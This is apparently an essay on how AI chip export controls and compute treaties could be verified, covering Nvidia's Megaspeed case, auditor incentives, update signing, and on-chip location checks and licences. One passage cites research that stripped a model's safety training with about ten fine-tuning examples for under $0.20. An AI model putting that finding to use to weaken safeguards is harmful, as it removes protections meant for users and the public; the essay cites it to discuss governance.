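Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed. Chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Megaspeed blocked some inspections. He said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then put Megaspeed on its no-sale list, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling.

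Before the hearing, Huang said that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Both statements could be true, because a chip in an unopened box isn't deployed. But a count that leaves out boxed chips can't rule out diversion. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't cover them either, because it monitors only running machines.

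Nvidia acted much faster than the government. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS didn't add the company to the Entity List, which bars it from buying advanced AI chips without a US licence, until 23 November 2026. Other suppliers had no official listing to warn them during those 17 months. Unlike a vendor, which can drop a customer on suspicion alone, an agency has to justify its decision. BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies could divert advanced products, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

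However, a vendor loses money whenever it finds a problem, and Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* describes testimony in which Huang acknowledged that Nvidia also has very little visibility beyond its direct customers.

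It wasn't clear who inside Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel as in charge of it, but the general counsel told them he wasn't. Nvidia has since created the position of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and a board committee that will retain outside experts. These changes are sensible, but Nvidia's management and board choose all of these people.

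A vendor can also set rules that nobody else has approved. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia's sales staff told cloud companies at least 51% of their revenue must come from customers outside China. The staff reportedly said this only verbally, so a cloud company that disagrees with Nvidia's judgement has no written rule to contest.

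### Regulators at home and abroad

BIS has legal powers over the sale, but it can't search a building in Singapore on its own authority. Its agents went with Singapore law enforcement when they checked Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The host government has police powers but may not know what to look for. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips. Sharing customer lists with host governments would be an easy improvement.

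BIS also has a small budget, as Avellar and Grunewald noted. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those cases allegedly involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, but six investigations can cover only a few of the many resellers and shell companies in the trade.

A regulator can also come under pressure. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. The reported order of events doesn't show that it did, but when an agency needs a company's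 records and expertise, people can suspect the company of influencing it.

Outsiders have more ways to investigate a public agency than a private company's decision to keep selling. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the department told Nvidia.

Domestic regulators have an easier job, because they have legal power over the developers and there are few enough large models to check each one. But they may lack people who can read the logs of a 29,000-chip training run and notice what is missing.

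### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Private auditors could provide the experts needed to check the evidence. An Illinois law introduces private audits of AI developers from 2028. One specialist firm can serve several regulators and developers, so they don't each have to hire their own experts.

The usual weakness of private auditing is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. A firm that reports a violation may lose that client and deter others. To avoid this, a regulator could license audit firms, assign them to developers at random, pay them from a levy on all developers, and have a second firm repeat some audits.

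Suppose a client is worth $2 million a year to an audit firm, and losing its licence would cost the firm $30 million. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten and the second auditor always finds a concealed violation, covering for the client has an expected cost of $3 million. This is slightly more than the client is worth, so the firm does better to report the violation. If the second auditor found only half of the concealed violations, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and the firm would do better to stay silent.

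Smuggling profits would make it harder to keep audits of exported chips honest. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. An auditor who overlooked ten missing racks would protect a price difference of $22 million, probably far more than the audit fee. BIS should therefore choose the auditor itself and send the challenges for the chips to sign. The auditor would mainly need to switch on the machines and open the boxes.

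### A device that must neither spy nor lie

Between rival states, no company or national agency is neutral. Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem for decades. For example, an inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a nuclear warhead. A radiation detector can confirm it, but the full reading would reveal secrets about the weapon. The host country must be sure that the device reveals only the agreed answer, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must be sure that the answer is true, which they call authentication.

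In nuclear inspections, the host will suspect that a detector supplied by the inspector hides a transmitter, and the inspector will suspect that one supplied by the host always gives the answer the host wants. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed computer that takes the reading and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into regular use.

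Monitoring devices in a declared data centre raise the same problem. The two sides could build devices that both trust in roughly this way:

1. Engineers from both sides design the device together and leave out every part it doesn't need, since spare memory is a good place to hide something.
2. They publish the design, so that outside specialists can look for flaws.
3. A factory that both sides monitor makes more devices than the data centre needs.
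4. A digital coin flip decides which devices the operator installs and which ones each side takes home to dismantle.
5. Both sides seal the installed devices. The inspector doesn't get a used one back, because its memory might contain the host's secrets.

Step 4 is needed because a published design doesn't show what the factory built. This step protects the inspector better than the host. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 power sensors and each side dismantles 50. If the host has altered 50 of the 1,000 so that they under-report, the inspector's sample has a 93% chance of including at least one. If the inspector has hidden a transmitter in one sensor, the host's sample has a 5% chance of including it.

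A sensor that reports false data hides only a small part of a large training run, but a single sensor that secretly sends data out may be enough to steal a secret. The host therefore also needs other protection, such as blocking radio signals and monitoring everything the sensors transmit.

### Who signs the updates

A software update can compromise a device that was trustworthy when it was installed. If one government alone held the signing key, it could quickly make every sensor spy or report false data. The simplest remedy is to make the device reject any update that both sides haven't signed.

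More governments could share the power to sign updates. Suppose there are nine keyholders, three chosen by the United States, three by China and three by other countries. If an update needs seven signatures, no two of these groups can approve it without the third. But any group can block an update, including an urgent security fix. Blocking an update is less serious than blocking an operating licence, because a sensor keeps running without the latest update, whereas a chip stops if it has no licence.

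Split keys don't protect against a hardware backdoor or against someone copying a particular chip's private key. The damage from theft of the chipmaker's root key is easier to limit. If the verifier records each chip's public key at the factory, the thief can't pass off a fake chip as one of the recorded chips.

### A rival or an international agency

A rival state has the strongest motive to find violations. It also has a motive to exaggerate them and to use inspections for spying, so other countries may not believe its reports. They would more readily accept findings from an international agency.

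*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for a multilateral institution similar in function to the IAEA, and notes that hardware mechanisms don't create institutional accountability by themselves. It also cites Epoch AI data that puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at roughly three-quarters and China's at about 15%. The two countries could therefore cover about 90% of it by inspecting only each other. Everyone else, including countries that would suffer if both cheated, would have to trust the results the two reported.

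IAEA inspectors collect and assess the evidence, but the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. This division spares inspectors from making a political decision. But a sound finding can lead to no action, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions.

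The table compares the possible verifiers for each objective.

| Verifier | Exported chips | Domestic training rules | Limits between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Can collect data and drop customers quickly, but shouldn't be the only judge | Can supply sales records and chip data | One side will distrust it |
| National regulator | Should decide, but needs the host country's help to inspect | Best placed to receive evidence and decide | Can act only for its own side |
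| Private auditor | Useful for site visits if BIS chooses it | Useful as extra expert staff | Its own government could put pressure on it |
| Rival state | No useful role | No useful role | Motivated to find violations, but also to spy and exaggerate |
| International agency | Importers might welcome it, but the exporter would lose control | Adds little to a regulator with courts | Most credible to other countries, but depends on its members |

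For export controls, the most practical division of roles is for Nvidia to make the chips and hold the keys, and for BIS to receive the signed evidence directly and decide what it means. A treaty needs to separate the roles further. Both sides should receive the evidence, an international technical team should assess it, and governments should decide how to respond.

### When the verifier fails

A captured verifier does the most damage if nobody else has the evidence. If Nvidia ignored a large customer's failed checks, BIS could find out by challenging the same chips itself. A second audit can likewise expose a dishonest auditor. If a treaty's international body came under one side's influence, each country would still have its own intelligence agencies.

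A hacker could steal the data or falsify it. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy chips are, how much power they draw and which machines share a site. This data would interest a competitor and, in wartime, help an enemy choose targets. A hacker who controlled Nvidia's checking service might also change failed results to passes for every customer at once. Sending a full copy of the data to a second organisation would expose the forgery but give thieves another place to steal from. The second organisation could instead store only hashes of the signed reports and ask for a few of the originals at random.

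Anyone accused because of an honest mistake needs a way to appeal. A company on the Entity List can ask the US government to remove it, but a customer on Nvidia's no-sale list has to persuade Nvidia. A developer can challenge a regulator's fine in court. Two rival states have no court that both would obey, and a public accusation would be hard to withdraw. Before reporting a violation to the governments, the technical team should therefore repeat the failed check on different equipment and let the accused state explain the result privately.

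## Using a feature built for one objective to serve another

Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence as a way to keep data centres running smoothly, and later turned it into a tool for export compliance. If other chip features can also serve new purposes, governments could have general-purpose features built into chips now and decide later how to use them.

The argument for building multi-purpose features into every chip now is that hardware takes years to change, nobody knows which rules governments will want by the time new chips are ready, and the different objectives need many of the same parts. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, come closest to making this case. But they propose only that researchers develop tools that governments and AI developers can later choose whether to use, which is a much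 smaller step. Aarne and Petrie also favour hardware that can be adapted to new rules, but they doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough for a treaty.

### How well the premises hold

Waiting to add a feature leaves more chips without it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and chipmakers add the feature to every new chip from today. After three years, chips without it would make up an eighth of the stock, even if owners kept all their old ones. If chipmakers started a year later, the share at that point would be a quarter.

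The long time it takes to change hardware is mainly a reason to prefer simple features. O'Gara and colleagues consider designs that need large changes to AI chips less promising because these could take several years to reach production. They value methods that also work on chips already in use more highly.

Future rules are also hard to predict. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes a "continuous churn of updates" to US export controls between 2022 and 2024. Without knowing the rule, nobody can say exactly what the chip should measure. A chip that counted only floating-point operations would miss work that a developer moved to integer arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues list other things to meter, including memory traffic, energy and clock cycles. They suggest that tracking several would leave regulators with a useful measure if AI development changes.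 However, each extra meter adds a circuit to design and protect.

The premise about shared parts holds up best. The table shows what four of the features described earlier would need.

| Part of the chip | Location check | Count of operations | Operating licence | Log of training snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret identity key | Yes | Yes | Only if renewal needs a signed reply | Yes |
| Signed firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
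| Memory the owner can't rewrite | Only for the key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meter the owner can't reset | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Circuit that stops the chip | No | No | Yes | No |

Some features could serve two objectives without changes. CNAS (2024) proposes an operating licence that could stop a chip if its owner had acquired it in violation of export controls, or if its user refused a legally required check.

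Sharing components also increases security risks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing security components would attract more attacks if governance depended on them, and that a successful attack could do more harm. If location checks and operation counts rely on the same key, a stolen key would let a smuggler fake a chip's location and also let a developer sign a false count of operations.

The argument supports strengthening the key, the firmware and the protected memory soon, but it is a much weaker reason to add meters and off switches before any rule needs them.

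### From cloud security to export checks

Cloud companies use a chip's attestation to reassure customers, so everyone involved normally wants the check to work. When attestation is used to enforce export controls, the chip's owner may be a smuggler who wants to defeat the check.

The signature also works well for the new objective, since an empty replica can't produce one. But the H100's security features don't stop an owner who can physically tamper with the chip.

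Physically modifying chip hardware can be worthwhile if the profit is high enough. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Extracting a key from inside a chip is much harder than rebuilding a card, but some designs wouldn't require it. If the key were in a separate module on the circuit board, a smuggler could leave the board in Johor to answer location checks and mount the AI chip on a new board in Shenzhen. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the components, so that each checks the others' identity and works only with those it was paired with.

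A few commercial products have to resist tampering by their owners. Many video games rely on a security chip called a trusted platform module (CNAS, 2024), and a player who wants to cheat owns the computer that contains it. But a cheating player has far less to gain than someone smuggling chips worth $36,000 to $50,000 each, so the use of these modules in games is weak evidence that similar protection would stop smugglers.

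### From export checks to domestic oversight

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it computes, and a domestic regulator usually knows the location already. Ansari lists location tracking among the mechanisms that agreements between two states require, but not among those that best serve domestic regulation.

The location checks could still help a regulator count chips. Suppose a developer reports a training run on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, but 40,000 chips at the site respond to location checks. At 40% utilisation, the other 11,000 could have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, which is more than the EU's threshold, so the regulator would have a good reason to ask about them. The regulator would also need the location firmware on domestic chips, but the Chip Security Act covers only exported ones.

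To check the developer's answer, the regulator needs a count of operations or a signed description of each job. A firmware update could add such a report using the same identity key, but it couldn't add a tamper-resistant counter that the designers left out of the chip.

A better candidate for reuse is a feature that developers want for their own protection. The H100's protected mode handles only jobs that fit on one chip, according to Ansari. O'Gara and colleagues say extending it to a cluster would probably require encrypting the fast links between chips, which would also make it harder to steal a model. A chip could then read only data it had a key for. Whoever handed out the keys would know how many chips were working together, and could limit the number. Regulators could use records of these keys to check the reported size of a cluster, provided the developer couldn't alter them.

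### From American enforcement to a treaty

The timing method used in location checks would also work for a treaty, since each government could run its own landmark servers. The keys are a harder problem, because Nvidia controls them and China has little reason to trust them.

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to fall short for other reasons. Chipmakers rush their security testing, and buyers cannot easily assess the result. The security features may also be tightly integrated with the maker's other proprietary systems, so a government would struggle to make another manufacturer copy them. This would be a problem if the treaty has to cover both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

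Even a published design can arouse suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If two blocs couldn't agree on one design, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

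### China's summons of Nvidia

Enforcement features can damage trust before anyone has built them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents.

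The regulator's statement referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, according to TRT World. The statement also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) describes, as background, Representative Bill Foster's May 2025 proposal to require tracking functions in Nvidia's chips.

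Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In its longer response, the August blog post against kill switches, Nvidia also said that researchers had found flaws in the Clipper chip that could let attackers tamper with its software. It rejected comparisons with "find my phone" because a phone's owner controls that feature and can choose whether to use it. Nvidia said it supported software for diagnostics and monitoring as long as the user knew about it and consented.

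That distinction was reasonable in 2025, but Nvidia has since made it harder to defend. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. A Chinese official could cite this as evidence that voluntary monitoring may not stay voluntary.

The vagueness of the American proposals made matters worse. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a press report that the Chip Security Act could allow remote kill switches. The June 2026 text addresses that worry, but it came almost a year after the summons.

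The dispute is good evidence that enforcement proposals make a rival less willing to trust the same chips, but weaker evidence that they make a treaty impossible. China is trying to build up its own chip industry, so it had a commercial motive to cast doubt on Nvidia. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. The two governments still agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026, though they haven't yet had to decide whether China would accept a signed report from an American chip.

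### The case for narrow features

The opposite approach is to build a feature that can do only one job. This gives attackers less to exploit, which is why O'Gara and colleagues suggest minimising the number of components that need defending.

Limits on linking chips involve a trade-off between flexibility and security. A "fixed set" lets a chip connect only to a predetermined group of chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, an adjustable cap, which lets a chip connect to any authorised chips up to a number that the regulator can change. This makes it easier to replace a broken chip or approve a larger cluster. But anyone who could forge the regulator's instruction could raise the cap on many chips at once, whereas a fixed set has no such instruction to forge.

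Buyers may also find a narrow feature easier to accept. A data centre operator in Malaysia can examine a location check and see that it reveals roughly how far away a chip is, but can't know what a processor will enforce if the rules haven't been written yet.

However, narrow features go out of date quickly. Ansari describes a proposal to cap links outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. This cap is only slightly slower than the link in the earlier example of low-bandwidth training, so it would do little to stop groups that rarely exchange updates.

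A good compromise is to fix what a feature can do but let its numerical settings change. A regulator could then lower the chip's speed limit with a signed update, but no update could make the feature record what the chip was computing.

### How powers spread

People find new uses for a hardware feature once it exists. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware features could help companies enforce such terms and restrict products to their intended uses. A feature that governments required for security could therefore also help Nvidia push customers towards more expensive chips.

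A new use can also require monitoring far more people. Gomes proposes using chip attestation to govern the fine-tuning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, $0.20 buys six minutes on one H100. Much smaller models can also run on consumer hardware. To catch fine-tuning this small, a monitoring system meant for training runs on 29,000 chips would have to cover almost everyone. Gomes acknowledges that such a system would need to protect civil liberties.

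O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and exempt gaming chips. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They also note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add. That is a fair point about those governments, but it doesn't address the risk to a company in a democracy that accepted a location check and later has to report its workloads. Legislators can reduce this risk by listing the permitted uses in the law, so that any new use needs another vote.

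### Designs that leave room for other uses

Updatable rules help most when the rule is likely to change but its purpose isn't. A signed update can change a compute threshold, an approved location or the length of a licence.

Replaceable keys would let a chip change verifiers. A chip sold under US export controls could generate a new identity key when it came under a treaty, with both sides watching, so that Nvidia's original key no longer mattered. This would address the fear that Nvidia had kept a copy of the old key, but not the fear of a hidden circuit. The cryptography also has to be replaceable. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, owners have to replace the hardware. Quantum computers could eventually make such methods obsolete.

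Public designs make it easier for several manufacturers to use the same security component. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples, and Ansari describes both as open-source designs for a root of trust. Such projects usually have little money, but governments could fund them cheaply compared with the cost of the chips.

Export rules can also set goals and let chipmakers choose how to meet them. rebuilding.tech proposed letting small buyers receive more chips without a licence, up to 1,700, if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. That was the limit under the US rules at the time. BIS has since abolished that exemption, but a similar certificate could work under other rules and would also give buyers a reason to want the feature.

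Devices outside the chip are the easiest to reuse because they can work with chips from any manufacturer. A network device that records traffic at a declared data centre could serve a domestic regulator first and a treaty later, once both sides had checked its design. It would not help against smuggling, since a smuggler could leave it behind.
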